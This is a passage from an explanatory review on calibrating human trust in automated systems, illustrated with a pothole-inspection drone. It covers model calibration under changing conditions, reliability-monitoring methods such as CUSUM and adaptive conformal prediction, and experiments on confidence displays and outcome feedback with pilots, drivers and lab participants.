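In the largest of these comparisons, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on real changes, such as a different hospital scanner or region. For single models, it helped most to add some unrelated pictures to the calibration data, about a tenth as many as the relevant ones. Photographs of textures worked even for medical scans. Models that started from large pretrained networks were also better calibrated, as were groups of models that averaged their predictions. These gains often came with worse calibration on familiar data, so a designer may have to accept somewhat less accurate confidence estimates in familiar conditions to get better ones when conditions change.

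Several of the newer models that Hekler and colleagues tested were underconfident on ordinary images and became better calibrated when the images were corrupted. On a set of skin images, however, calibration got worse as errors increased. Taylor and colleagues also found underconfidence in a model they fitted to estimate the probability that each detection was real. Its calibration error was 0.11 percentage points on ordinary road scenes, but in fog, 17% of the detections it rated at about 9% were real. A designer therefore can't simply subtract a safety margin from the stated figure, because that figure may be too low or too high.

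Confidence estimates matter most when the input is severely degraded, and those of small vision-language models are poor in such conditions. In Ferdous's darkest condition, one model's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but the confidence it stated in words was still 87%. Ferdous also measured the average probability the model assigned to the words of its answer. In milder conditions, this separated right answers from wrong ones very well (AUROC of 0.92 or more in most of them). In the darkest condition, the average probability dropped by only 0.057 and no longer separated them reliably. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model, which would serve as a condition sensor. Fauzan and Surya found similar results in fog. At a visibility of 1.95 meters, four of the five models had accuracy at or near chance, but their average internal confidences were 0.68 to 0.84.

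By contrast, when the options included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", those four models chose it 85% to 97% of the time at 7.8 meters. Replacing it with "I don't know" cut one model's rate from 85% to 53%. When the models were asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the object was a car, with "I cannot tell" as a third option, they chose that option at most 10% of the time. This is discouraging for pothole inspection, where the question is also yes or no.

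Much larger models can also be overconfident. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Over 87 valid problems, its average stated probability of success was 62%, but it settled only 9, or 10%. Its ratings were still useful for ranking the problems, since it settled 4 of the 17 it rated at 75% or higher and 5 of the other 70. Open conjectures are an extreme case, and the model had selected the ones for which it gave high ratings. On a question-answering test, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found a smaller gap. An OpenAI model stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while an Anthropic model was close to calibrated on the easier version of the test. *ConfidenceBench*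 (2026) reports that two leading models predicted their own correctness better than a human tester did, but that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Designers therefore have to repeat the calibration test with every new version.

Even a perfectly calibrated detector can miss many objects, because calibration error is measured only on the objects it reports. At night, YOLO11m's calibration error was 0.014, lower than on clear days, although it missed 17 of 22 trucks. Similarly, a pothole drone's confidence in its reports is a poor guide to how many potholes it is missing.

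### Counting checked results

Checking answers against the truth measures reliability directly, but it takes time. The obvious method is to use a moving window, the share of right answers among the last n. Its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the reliability. For a window of 20, that is 0.07 at a reliability of 90% and 0.11 at 50%, so a reading of 80% could easily come from a drone that is still 90% reliable. The window also still contains fine-weather results after a storm begins. Each storm result that replaces one of them lowers the expected reading by 2 percentage points, so it takes eight to bring the reading below the 75% at which a typical user should switch to Manual. A window of 5 would replace the old results sooner, but its standard error is 0.13 at 90% and 0.22 at 50%.

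An exponentially weighted average gives recent results more weight. Each result counts as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and the estimate moves a fixed fraction, w, of the way toward it. The user's lagging trust in the first section follows the same rule. With w = 0.1, the estimate is about as noisy as one from a window of 19 results, but its expected value falls below 75% after five storm results, compared with eight for the window.

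Both methods estimate a level. A cumulative-sum alarm, often called CUSUM, instead asks whether reliability has fallen from one specified level to another. It keeps a running score, starting at zero, and adds to it the logarithm of how much more probable each result would be after the fall than before. For a fall from 90% to 50%:

error: ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) = ln 5 = +1.61

correct result: ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) = −0.59

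If the score would drop below zero, it resets to zero, so a long run of good results cannot make it very negative and delay a later alarm. The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold, here 4.6. Suppose the first storm results are wrong, right, wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong. The score goes to 1.61, 1.02, 2.63, 4.24, 3.65, 3.06 and 4.67, and the alarm sounds at the seventh result.

In the storm, half the results are errors, so the score rises by an average of 0.5 × 1.61 − 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.51 per checked item. Reaching the threshold of 4.6 takes about nine items on average. There is a one-in-eight chance that the first three items are all errors, which is enough to reach it, but it can also take far longer than nine. The threshold is about ln 100, which guarantees an average of at least roughly 100 checked items between false alarms while reliability stays at 90%. Lowering it to 3.2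 shortens the average delay to about six items but reduces the guaranteed average between false alarms to about 25.

The alarm is also tuned to a particular drop in reliability. If reliability falls only to 70%, the score rises by just 0.07 per item on average, even though a user who gets 75% right would then do better with Manual. Detecting recovery requires a second alarm with the signs reversed. This alarm takes about twelve items to detect a return from 50% to 90%, because good results are weaker evidence of a change than errors are.

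The storms in Okamura's second experiment lasted eight checkpoints. With these delays, an alarm based on checked results would on average sound just after such a storm had ended, and would warn users not to trust the drone as it became reliable again. A rain gauge or light meter would detect the storm at its first checkpoint. Designers therefore need condition sensors for changes that come and go quickly. Checked results are better suited to lasting changes that the sensors don't detect, such as a scratched lens or a faulty software update.

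### When the truth comes late or never

Getting nine checked items may take far more than nine inspections, because ground truth, the correct answer used to judge the system, often arrives late and sometimes only for some items. A repair crew visits only the places where the drone reported a pothole, so it discovers false alarms but not misses. In the 100-checkpoint example from the first section, crews would find that 79% of reports were true in fine weather and 30% in a storm. They would see the decline, but they would never visit the 15 potholes that the drone missed in the storm.

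In a random audit, a person re-inspects a sample of all items, whichever verdict the system gave. If auditors check one inspection in ten, the alarm's average delay grows from nine inspections to about 90. They can check more items during storms, when errors are common, but must then keep the results for each kind of weather separate, because the overall average depends on the mix of weather. Failures in other small subsets of cases can go unseen in the same way (*From Tea Leaves to System Maps*, 2025).

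*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) shows how an alarm can miss a decline in reliability when true outcomes arrive late. In a simulation, a classifier that handled 300 cases a day gradually became less precise, and an alarm was set to sound if precision dropped by more than 5%. When outcomes were available immediately, the alarm sounded soon after the decline began. With a one-week delay, it lagged by several steps of 500 cases each. With delays of months to years, which are realistic for mental health outcomes, it never sounded before the simulation ended.

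Some methods monitor a system without knowing the correct answers. They compare incoming data with the data the system was tested on and raise an alarm when the two differ. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, adapted statistical process control, a family of methods from factory quality control that includes CUSUM, to do this on very large datasets. They report that it detected changes more often than earlier methods when computing time was limited. But such methods can detect only changes in the inputs, a basic limit cited in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026). If a road authority begins to count shallower holes as potholes, the drone's error rate changes while the images look the same. Inputs can also change without affecting reliability. The same paper cites a study of deployed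 supply chain models in which every statistical test for a shift was highly significant and none of the shifts mattered in practice. In the simulated classifier, monitors of this kind gave false alerts before the decline and no reliable signal during it. An input alarm is more useful as a scope check, because it is evidence that the table of conditions may no longer apply.

Adaptive conformal prediction uses checked results in another way. Ordinary conformal prediction has a model return a set of answers that includes the right one with a chosen frequency, say 90%. For a pothole the set may be "pothole", "no pothole" or both, and "both" means that the system can't tell. The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the calibration data, which a storm violates. Gibbs and Candès proposed adaptive conformal inference in 2021 to deal with such shifts, as *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed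 Feedback* (2026) recounts. After each result, the method adjusts the error rate that it uses to build the next set:

next rate = current rate + γ × (target error rate − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the rate by 4.5 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.5. Three misses in a row take it from 10% to below zero, and the system then answers "both" until enough hits have raised it again. That would be sensible in a storm, but the guarantee covers only the long-run average, so sets that are too cautious in fine weather can make up for sets that are too narrow in storms. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) identifies slow adaptation as a weakness of existing methods and tries to speed it up by revising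 past predictions using new data.

These methods can tolerate late or missing answers, but with drawbacks. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves a version of the guarantee for answers that arrive up to D rounds late or never, but some terms in its error bound grow in proportion to D. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) treats a system that requests the truth for only some cases. If answers can be up to n rounds late, it runs n copies of the method in rotation, so each copy learns from only one case in n. Neither solution makes an old answer relevant to the present. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* argues that an answer must still be useful when it arrives. If results from a storm come in on a sunny day, an average of the latest results will fall while the drone is performing best.

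Late results are still useful if each is stored with the conditions in which the system gave its answer. Suppose the storm estimate in the drone's table comes from 200 test images, of which the system got 100 right. A week after five storms of eight checkpoints each, auditors report that it got 28 of the 40 right. Pooling the two sets raises the storm estimate from 50% to 128 ÷ 240, or 53%. This is too late for those five storms, but the table will have the new figure when a sensor detects the next one.

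## Showing the current reliability at all times

The most direct way to use an estimate of the system's reliability is to keep it on the screen, so that the user can read it before every decision, whichever mode they used last. The designer has to choose which figure to show, in what form, how often to update it, and whether to explain changes. Such displays have helped pilots and drivers in simulators but made little or no difference in several desk-based tasks.

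### Which figure, and in what form

A display can show how reliable the system is under present conditions, or how confident it is in a particular decision. The invented table of drone confidence in the previous section shows how much each display could help. In fine weather, the drone was right at 90 of 100 checkpoints, but at only 14 of the 20 where its confidence averaged 65%. A user who is right 75% of the time by eye would get 15 of those 20 right, one more than the drone. In the storm, the drone was right at 50 of 100 checkpoints. If a display of present conditions led the same user to inspect all 100 by eye, the user would get 75 right, 25 more than the drone. Showing the drone's confidence in each decision would not have helped, because its confidence was as high in the storm as in fine weather.

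Confidence in a single decision is more useful when conditions are steady and errors are concentrated in items that are difficult for the system. But the system can compute this confidence only after it has processed the item. A user who must choose between Auto and Manual beforehand can see it only if the system processes every item in the background.

A number is the easiest way of showing reliability to compare with the user's own capability or with a break-even point. It can also look more precise than it is, since a figure of 87% may rest on 200 test images. Categories and colors are quicker to read, but the designer has to set their boundaries, and one boundary rarely suits every user. If green means "above 70%", a drone that is right 72% of the time gets a green light, although a user who is right 75% of the time should inspect by hand if only accuracy matters. A trend line also shows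 recent reliability, so the user can see it falling before it gets too low, but the line takes longer to read.

Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, argue that people often judge such indicators by mental shortcuts, especially when they lack the time or knowledge to study the indicators. That would favor simple formats, but Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*, found no sign that the format mattered. Participants chose prescription drug plans with the help of an automated adviser. Its confidence appeared as a number, bar, pie chart, color, verbal category or face, and most of these came with and without the number. Neither stated trust nor behavior differed between the formats. Participants who saw no confidence display did about as well as the rest, which led Price to doubt that the others were using it. One possible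 reason is that comparing plans already took all their attention. Price recommends testing any confidence display against a group that has none, because estimating confidence takes substantial resources and may bring no benefit.

How often a reliability display updates depends on what it is based on. A reliability figure looked up for the current weather changes only when the weather does. Confidence in single decisions changes with every item, and an estimate based on checked results shifts slightly with each new result. Frequent updates show a change sooner, but they also show more noise.

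### Pilots in icing conditions

The best-known experiment supporting a continuous display is McGuirl and Sarter (2006), *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Ice on an aircraft can make it stall, and the right response depends on where the ice is. Recovering from a stall of the tailplane, the small wing at the back, takes roughly the opposite control inputs from a stall of the main wing. The pilots in the experiment had a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle the ice but could be wrong.

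Thirty instructor pilots, in two groups of 15, each flew 28 landing approaches in a simulator with a moving cockpit. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability. The other group also saw a continually updated plot of the aid's confidence over time.

Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and their estimates of the aid's accuracy were closer to the truth. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, which may partly explain why they had fewer stalls. When the aircraft responds badly, a pilot who saw that the aid's confidence was low has more reason to suspect the diagnosis than one who knows only the aid's average accuracy.

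The experiment supports the argument that an average leaves out too much. It shows less clearly which feature of the display helped, because the updated group saw both the current confidence and its history. Every group got some reliability information, so the experiment cannot show whether knowing the average was better than knowing nothing. All the participants were also instructors, who could tell from the aircraft's behavior whether a response was working, while an inspector looking at a photograph of a road gets no such evidence.

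*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter et al.) reports an earlier icing experiment in which pilots who received inaccurate information from a display did worse than pilots with no aid. Twenty-seven pilots, in three groups of nine, each flew 20 approaches. One group had no aid, one had a status display that reported the icing condition, and one had a command display that showed the pilot what to do. Accurate information from either display improved performance. The harm from inaccurate information was greatest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter et al. therefore preferred status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

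### Drivers and the limits of automation

Seppelt and Lee (2019), in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, compared a continuous display with warnings that came only at certain moments. In a driving simulator, 48 drivers used adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed or, behind a slower vehicle, a set distance. The driver must take over when the system reaches its limits, for example when the car ahead brakes too hard. The continuous display showed how close the system was to those limits. Compared with drivers who had only warnings, drivers who had this display relied on the cruise control more appropriately, understood it better, and more often acted before a failure instead of reacting to it.

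A system's distance from its limit differs from its probability of being correct. A driver who sees that distance shrinking can prepare while the system is still working, whereas a warning may come too late, as in the Tesla crashes. However, the distance is useful only when engineers know where the limit is. They know how hard a cruise control can brake, but they may not know how much fog would make a neural network fail.

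In 2013, Helldin and colleagues gave drivers of an automated car a display of its ability to drive itself in poor weather. The display had seven bars on the instrument panel, each standing for one level of ability. Drivers who saw the bars took over faster when they had to than drivers who didn't, and they could also spend longer on other activities. Good calibration should have both effects, because drivers who know when the car can cope don't have to watch the road equally closely all the time.

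*Automation Transparency*, another study of automated driving, found a similar benefit. Drivers who saw how uncertain the system was adjusted their behavior to several levels of uncertainty, were more aware of the situation before critical moments, and took over more safely. But the visual display significantly increased their workload and interfered with their other activities. Drivers had to keep looking at it to know whether anything had changed. The two studies' findings differ on whether a display frees attention or uses it up, which probably depends on how often the driver has to look and how much there is to read.

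### Confidence in a single decision

Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, tested whether people respond to a confidence figure that changes from one decision to the next. Forty-one students searched simulated radar images for a military target. Each image appeared for one second, followed by an automated aid's confidence that it contained a target, shown as a number on a colored bar. The figure was 25%, 50% or 75%, and it was well calibrated, so 75% of the images marked 75% contained a target. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right.

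With clear images, participants reported a target in 34% of the images marked 25%, 52% of those marked 50%, and 77% of those marked 75%. Spain and Bliss conclude that participants calibrated their behavior to the aid's confidence, but they also report that participants wrongly reported a target in 63% of the empty images marked 75%, compared with 26% of those marked 25%.

That cost is smaller than it looks, because few of the images marked 75% were empty. Each participant saw 24 clear images at each level, of which 6 were empty at 75% and 18 at 25%. The rates amount to about four false alarms at 75% and five at 25%. It also makes sense to report a target on weaker evidence when targets are common. Based on the published averages, participants were right on about 17 of the 24 images at either level. They would have been right on 18 if they had ignored the images and always answered "target"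 at 75% and "no target" at 25%. By that measure, they gave the aid's confidence too little weight.

Participants also took the aid's reputation into account. Half had read that it was an advanced system, and the other half that it was obsolete. When the images were poor and the aid's confidence was 75%, the first group reported a target in 85% of images and the second in 74%, although the aid performed identically for both. Users can therefore differ in how much they rely on the same confidence figure, depending on what they have heard about the system.

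Other experiments found no benefit. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), participants managed uncrewed vehicles with automated advice. Showing them the system's confidence didn't improve how accurately they used the advice, how quickly they decided, their workload or their trust. The paper contrasts this with studies in which graded alarms, which signal how likely a fault is, did help. Participants in those studies also had a second task, so they had less time to check the advice and may have relied more on the alarm's grading. If that is right, confidence displays should help busy users most, provided they are easy enough to read.

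Users can also benefit from a displayed figure without making full use of it. In *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* (2020), participants judged weather hazards to aircraft with a tool that displayed probabilities. The study measured their error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they stated and the outcome (1 if the hazard occurred, 0 if it didn't). Compared with no tool, the most accurate version reduced this error by 41%, while a version about as accurate as current weather forecasts reduced it by only 7%. Even with the most accurate version, participants' own probabilities were much less well calibrated than the tool's. The paper suggests training users and telling them how accurate the tool is.

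### Wording, causes and raw data

A designer who shows reliability in words can describe it as a chance of success or as a chance of failure. People often react more strongly to possible losses than to equal gains, so the choice might matter. *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 30 participants in a simulated automated car driving through fog. At an intersection, the car suggested braking or going straight on, and its suggestion was correct in 100%, 75% or 50% of trials, depending on the group. Before each trial, participants read a sentence such as "The system has a relatively high chance of driving task success", or a negative version describing a relatively low chance of failure. They then played a word game until the car neared the intersection, where they had seven seconds to accept or reject the suggestion.

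The wording had no significant effect on trust, response time or how often participants followed the suggestion. Average trust on a five-point scale was 3.56 with the negative wording and 3.47 with the positive. But this was a weak test of whether wording affects reliance, because participants made the right choice in 98% of trials, evidently because they could see whether a pedestrian was there. They followed 52%, 76% and 100% of suggestions in the three groups, almost exactly the share that was correct. A driver who ignored the sentence and looked at the road would have done the same. Wording may matter more when users can't check whether a suggestion is correct.

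Li and colleagues also found that participants with the most reliable system were the least aware of their surroundings. One of them had practically stopped watching the road by the last few trials. Accurately displaying high reliability may therefore leave users less prepared when reliability drops.

Naming the cause of a drop in reliability, such as fog, ice or glare, lets users check it against what they can see and helps them judge how long the problem will last. It may also tell them whether their own capability has fallen. Darkness that causes errors in the drone's software also makes the photograph harder for a person to read, while a faulty software update affects only the drone. The experiments on this point mostly tested transparency, a broader category that covers information about how a system reached its advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* found that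 such information helped where confidence figures had not. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, cites an analysis of earlier studies in which transparency increased trust and reliance and reduced errors.

Short's own two experiments tested one form of transparency, showing the raw data beside a forecast. Students advised a school on whether to close for snow, which it should do if at least 6 inches fell. A fictitious forecasting service predicted the snowfall, and following its forecasts led to the right decision 70% or 90% of the time. Each participant saw 10 forecasts with raw data (temperature, humidity, air pressure and the storm's direction) and 10 without. Nobody told them how reliable the forecasts were, so they had to learn it from the results.

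In the first experiment, with 208 participants, the raw data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong. Showing the data raised trust in individual forecasts but had no significant effect on how often participants followed them or on their final trust in the service. More than three quarters of participants preferred the forecasts with raw data, and over half thought those forecasts were more accurate, though they weren't. Participants made fewer correct decisions with the raw data than without it.

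The choice of forecasts may explain that last result. Participants were more likely to go against a forecast close to 6 inches. In the 90% condition without raw data, the service predicted 6 inches twice and was wrong on one of them. With raw data, it also predicted 6 inches twice but was right both times, and its one error came on a forecast of 4 inches. Participants who went against 30% of the 6-inch forecasts and followed all the others would be right 90% of the time without raw data and 84% with it, even if the raw data did not influence them.

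Participants followed about 85% of the forecasts that were 70% reliable. Users with no better information of their own are most accurate when they follow every forecast. Going against 15% of them at random would lower accuracy from 70% to 0.85 × 70% + 0.15 × 30% = 64%. Short, however, considers 85% too many, on the view that users should follow a system as often as it is right.

The second experiment, with 163 participants, changed the raw data to match the snow that actually fell, so anyone who understood it could spot a bad forecast. Across both experiments, Short reports that raw data tended to help most when reliability was lower, and that participants tended to rely too little on highly reliable forecasts. The important difference for designers is whether raw data can reveal an error or only repeats the system's conclusion in another form, and users may like both kinds equally well.

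### Why displays fail

A display can fail because nobody looks at it. A driver who glances at the instrument cluster every 20 seconds will notice a change after 10 seconds on average, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels about 280 meters. Adding sound can help. In a second experiment, Seppelt and Lee compared a visual display, an auditory display and a combination of the two, and the combination worked best. It is less clear whether people keep paying attention over months, because none of the 96 papers that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed reported a field study, and participants in a laboratory have little else to look at.

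Users may also see the display and not act on it, as the drone pilots with a visible reliability indicator seem to have done when the storm came. Users need to compare the system's reliability with their own, and the display shows only the system's. Their self-confidence can outweigh the displayed figure, as in the self-confidence experiment described earlier.

One remedy would be to mark the user's own capability, or the break-even point, on the same scale as the system's reliability, so that the user can see which is higher. This proposal would need testing. A stronger remedy is to tell the user what to do, but this is risky because in the icing experiments, pilots with command displays lost most when the information was wrong.

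A display based on a noisy estimate will change even when the system's reliability hasn't. Suppose the drone is steadily right 80% of the time, and the display shows "good" when at least 16 of its last 20 checked results were right and "poor" otherwise. By chance alone, the display will show "poor" 37% of the time and change about seven times in every 100 checked results. A user who sees these changes and finds nothing different on the road may reasonably start ignoring them.

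Engineers can reduce flicker by using two thresholds, as a thermostat does. The display might change to "poor" only when 13 or fewer of the last 20 results were right, and back to "good" only when at least 17 were. At a steady 80% reliability, any given set of 20 results has only about a 9% chance of triggering the change to "poor". However, the display also responds more slowly to real changes. When a storm cuts reliability from 90% to 50%, the expected number of correct results takes about 13 checked results to fall to the lower threshold, compared with eight for the single threshold. Another solution is a trend line like the one in the icing experiment, which lets users see for themselves whether a dip is unusual. A display based on weather sensors doesn't flicker as long as the sensor readings are steady.

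A display is most dangerous when its figure is wrong and users follow it. If a language model reports 98% confidence but is right 82% of the time, like the one in the previous section, a user who could get 90% right by looking things up would skip the search and do worse. The gap between confidence and accuracy can widen when the input is poor, as it did for Ferdous's vision-language model in the dark. Making the display clearer would not correct the figure and would mislead more people.

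The first remedy is therefore to test the figure in bad conditions, and to lower it when a separate sensor detects fog or darkness, regardless of the model's confidence score. Liao and Sundar make the related point that the people who build a system choose its signs of trustworthiness, and may choose them badly or even use them to deceive. They propose favoring signs that take more resources to produce, because these are harder to fake.

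## Showing results: how users learn that reliability has changed

Outcome feedback shows users whether a decision was correct, so they can judge the system's reliability themselves instead of relying on a displayed figure. But even a system with steady reliability makes errors, so users have to work out which errors are due to chance and which mean that reliability has changed.

### What one result does to trust

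The exponentially weighted average described earlier is also a common model of human learning, the delta rule. Using a separate fraction for errors lets them weigh more than successes:

after a correct result: new trust = old trust + a × (100 − old trust)

after an error: new trust = old trust − b × old trust

If a and b are equal, this is the ordinary delta rule. The table shows how a user's trust in the drone changes from 80% over ten checkpoints, eight of which the drone gets right. In one column a and b are both 0.1. In the other b is 0.2, so errors count twice as much as correct results. The rates are invented.

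| Checkpoint | Drone's result | Trust, equal weights | Trust, errors count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 82 | 82 |
| 2 | Right | 84 | 84 |
| 3 | Right | 85 | 85 |
| 4 | Wrong | 77 | 68 |
| 5 | Right | 79 | 72 |
| 6 | Right | 81 | 74 |
| 7 | Right | 83 | 77 |
| 8 | Right | 85 | 79 |
| 9 | Wrong | 76 | 63 |
| 10 | Right | 79 | 67 |

Suppose the user gets 75% right by eye. With equal weights, trust never drops below 75%, so the user keeps pressing Auto, which is the better choice if the drone's reliability is 80%. If errors count double, one error lowers trust to 68%, and it takes three correct results to bring it back above 75%. More experience doesn't correct this, because in the long run trust averages the level at which gains and losses balance. That level is 100 × a × p ÷ (a × p + b × (1 − p)), where p is the system's reliability and a and b are the weights for correct results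 and errors. For an 80% reliable drone, it is 80% with equal weights and about 67% if errors count double.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured these steps in a memory test. The 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, spent four minutes on a distracting task, and then completed 40 trials in which they picked which of two pictures they had seen. After they chose, an automated aid recommended one of the two. Participants then gave a final answer, learned whether it was right, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. Because there were only two pictures, this feedback also showed whether the aid had been right. The aid was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable, depending on the group, and participants knew only that it was imperfect.

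| Participant's first answer | Aid's recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

An error moved trust about three times as far as a success. A difference of this size doesn't show that people overreact to errors, though researchers often call it a negativity bias. Under the delta rule with equal weights, trust that starts at 75 falls three times as far after an error as it rises after a success, because 75 is three times as far from 0 as from 100. Participants who were right throughout gained 1.2 points from a correct recommendation and lost 3.7 from a wrong one. With changes of that size, trust holds steady when the aid is right 76% of the time, which is within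 the accuracy range of the aids in the experiment.

Trust at the end of the 40 trials gives more reason to suspect a bias. It averaged 57, 74 and 82 for the aids that were 70%, 80% and 90% reliable. The formula's long-run averages are 70, 80 and 90 if successes and errors count equally, and 54, 67 and 82 if errors count double. The comparison is rough because participants rated their trust on a scale from "I don't trust it at all" to "I trust it completely", not as a probability.

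Yang and colleagues also found an outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. When participants had first chosen the right picture, a wrong recommendation lowered their trust in the aid by 5.0 points if they followed it and 3.7 if they kept their own answer, even though the error was equally good evidence about the aid's reliability in both cases. By the same pattern, an error that the inspector catches would reduce trust in a drone less than one that reaches the repair crew.

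In a contrast effect, people judge something by comparing it with something else, here their own performance. A correct recommendation raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a participant's wrong answer, but by 1.2 when the participant had already been right. A wrong recommendation lowered trust somewhat more when the participant had initially been right, though that difference was only marginally significant. A system whose correct recommendations are mostly on items its users find easy may therefore gain little trust from them.

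One weakness in the evidence for outcome bias is that participants chose whether to follow the aid. Those who gave up a right answer were probably less sure of it, so the trials differed in more than their outcome. Even so, designers can easily guard against the bias by showing the system's result and the user's result separately, so that an error the user caught still counts as the system's error.

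### When an unreliable system improves

Trust may not recover when a system becomes more reliable. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked participants to judge which color dominated an image, with recommendations from an automated aid whose reliability changed over 300 trials. When the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50%, trust started high and declined. Trust also declined when reliability rose from 50% to 100%. In a second experiment, reliability rose from 70% to 100%, and trust rose with it.

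These participants got no feedback on their accuracy, so they had to judge the aid mainly by whether it agreed with them, which is weak evidence of reliability. Suppose a user gets 75% of the images right, and the aid's errors are independent of the user's. They will agree on 50% of images when the aid is no better than a coin toss, and on only 75% when it is perfect. A user who doesn't know which is wrong may blame the aid for the remaining disagreements. This would also fit another finding, that reliability influenced trust more when participants were more self-confident, since a confident user has more reason to treat agreement as a sign that the aid is right.

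Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that people start using automation only once it is reliable enough. A manufacturer can follow that advice when releasing a product, but it doesn't help a user whose drone has been working well and then flies into a storm.

Their follow-up, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), separated trust from behavior and presented the color task as a soil survey. Participants decided whether an image split 51 to 49 was mostly blue or mostly orange, saw the aid's recommendation, and then gave a final answer. The aid's reliability changed by 10 percentage points every 50 trials, rising from 50% to 100% for one group of 40 people and falling from 100% to 50% for the other 40. The researchers had recruited 139 people but dropped those whose first answers were less than 56.7% accurate, which may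 have removed some of the people who most needed the aid.

Participants rated their trust every 10 trials, and the ratings did not change significantly in either group. Holland and colleagues did find a change in dependence, which they measured as the share of disagreements in which participants switched to the aid's answer. It rose by about 2 percentage points per block of 50 trials as the aid improved, and fell by about 3 as the aid got worse. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was. The changes were small, adding up to about 10 and 15 percentage points over the whole experiment, while the aid's reliability changed by 50.

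Other work suggests that people respond too weakly to reliable automation. *Leaving money on the table* compared how well 127 participants did in a signal detection task with how well they could have done by making the best possible use of a diagnostic aid. They fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

### Whether feedback restores trust

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave their 80 participants feedback that the earlier color experiments lacked. After every trial, participants learned the true answer and whether their own had been correct. The aid's reliability again rose from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%, in steps of 10 percentage points every 50 trials. Holland and Neyedli expected trust to rise and fall with the aid's reliability.

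Feedback after every trial did not lead people to regain trust in an aid that had improved. Average trust stayed flat in both groups, and the group that started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout. As a result, in the last 50 trials, people whose aid was now always right trusted it less than people whose aid was now no more accurate than a coin toss.

Holland and Neyedli conclude that feedback may have stabilized trust, because trust had declined in both groups in the original experiment. That is hard to establish from these studies. Trust was also flat in the 2024 follow-up, which gave no feedback, and neither study assigned some people to get feedback and others to get none. The test comparing the two groups also has 452 degrees of freedom, but a test on 80 people would be expected to have about 78. If the analysis treated repeated ratings from one person as independent, it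 overstated the certainty of the difference between the groups and may have missed gradual changes within each person.

Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability, which Holland and Neyedli take as a sign that participants relied on the aid throughout, perhaps complacently. This pattern doesn't show that participants adjusted their reliance. Suppose a user who gets 75% right alone switches to the aid's answer in half of all disagreements, whatever its reliability. The user's final accuracy will still rise from 62.5% when the aid is 50% reliable to 87.5% when it is perfect.

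### Learning to rate a ship classifier

Feedback had more effect in three experiments on classifying ships, perhaps because participants had to estimate a probability. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiments and reanalyzes the data from 240 students. For each ship on a map, a student chose one of six types, saw the automation's recommendation and accepted or rejected it. The student then learned the correct type and estimated the probability that the automation's next classification would be correct. Nobody told the students when the automation's reliability changed.

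In the first experiment, the automation was 90% reliable for one group and 60% for the other over the first 40 vessels, then 75% for both over the next 80. In the second, which covered 160 vessels, reliability alternated between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels for two groups, starting high for one and low for the other, and stayed at 75% for a third group. In the last experiment, students read that the automation had been 90% reliable in the past. Reliability stayed at that level for the first 40 vessels, dropped to 70%, 50% or 30% for the next 40, and returned to 90% for the remaining 80.

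In *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022), students' estimates of the automation's reliability moved toward the true value but lagged behind it and never fully caught up. The slider for the estimate started at 50% each time, which may have pulled answers toward the middle. Students also gave lower estimates during periods of high reliability that followed periods of low reliability. They accepted more advice when they rated the automation above their own classifications, as the "confidence vs. trust" hypothesis predicts, but low reliability weakened the link between their estimates and their behavior.

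Participants in both the ship and color experiments got feedback after every decision, but only the students in the ship experiment clearly adjusted their judgments as reliability changed. Those students gave a probability after every vessel, while participants in the color experiment reported every 10 trials whether they could trust the system. Reliability also changed mostly in large jumps in the ship experiment and in small steps in the color experiment. No experiment has varied these features separately, so it isn't clear which one matters.

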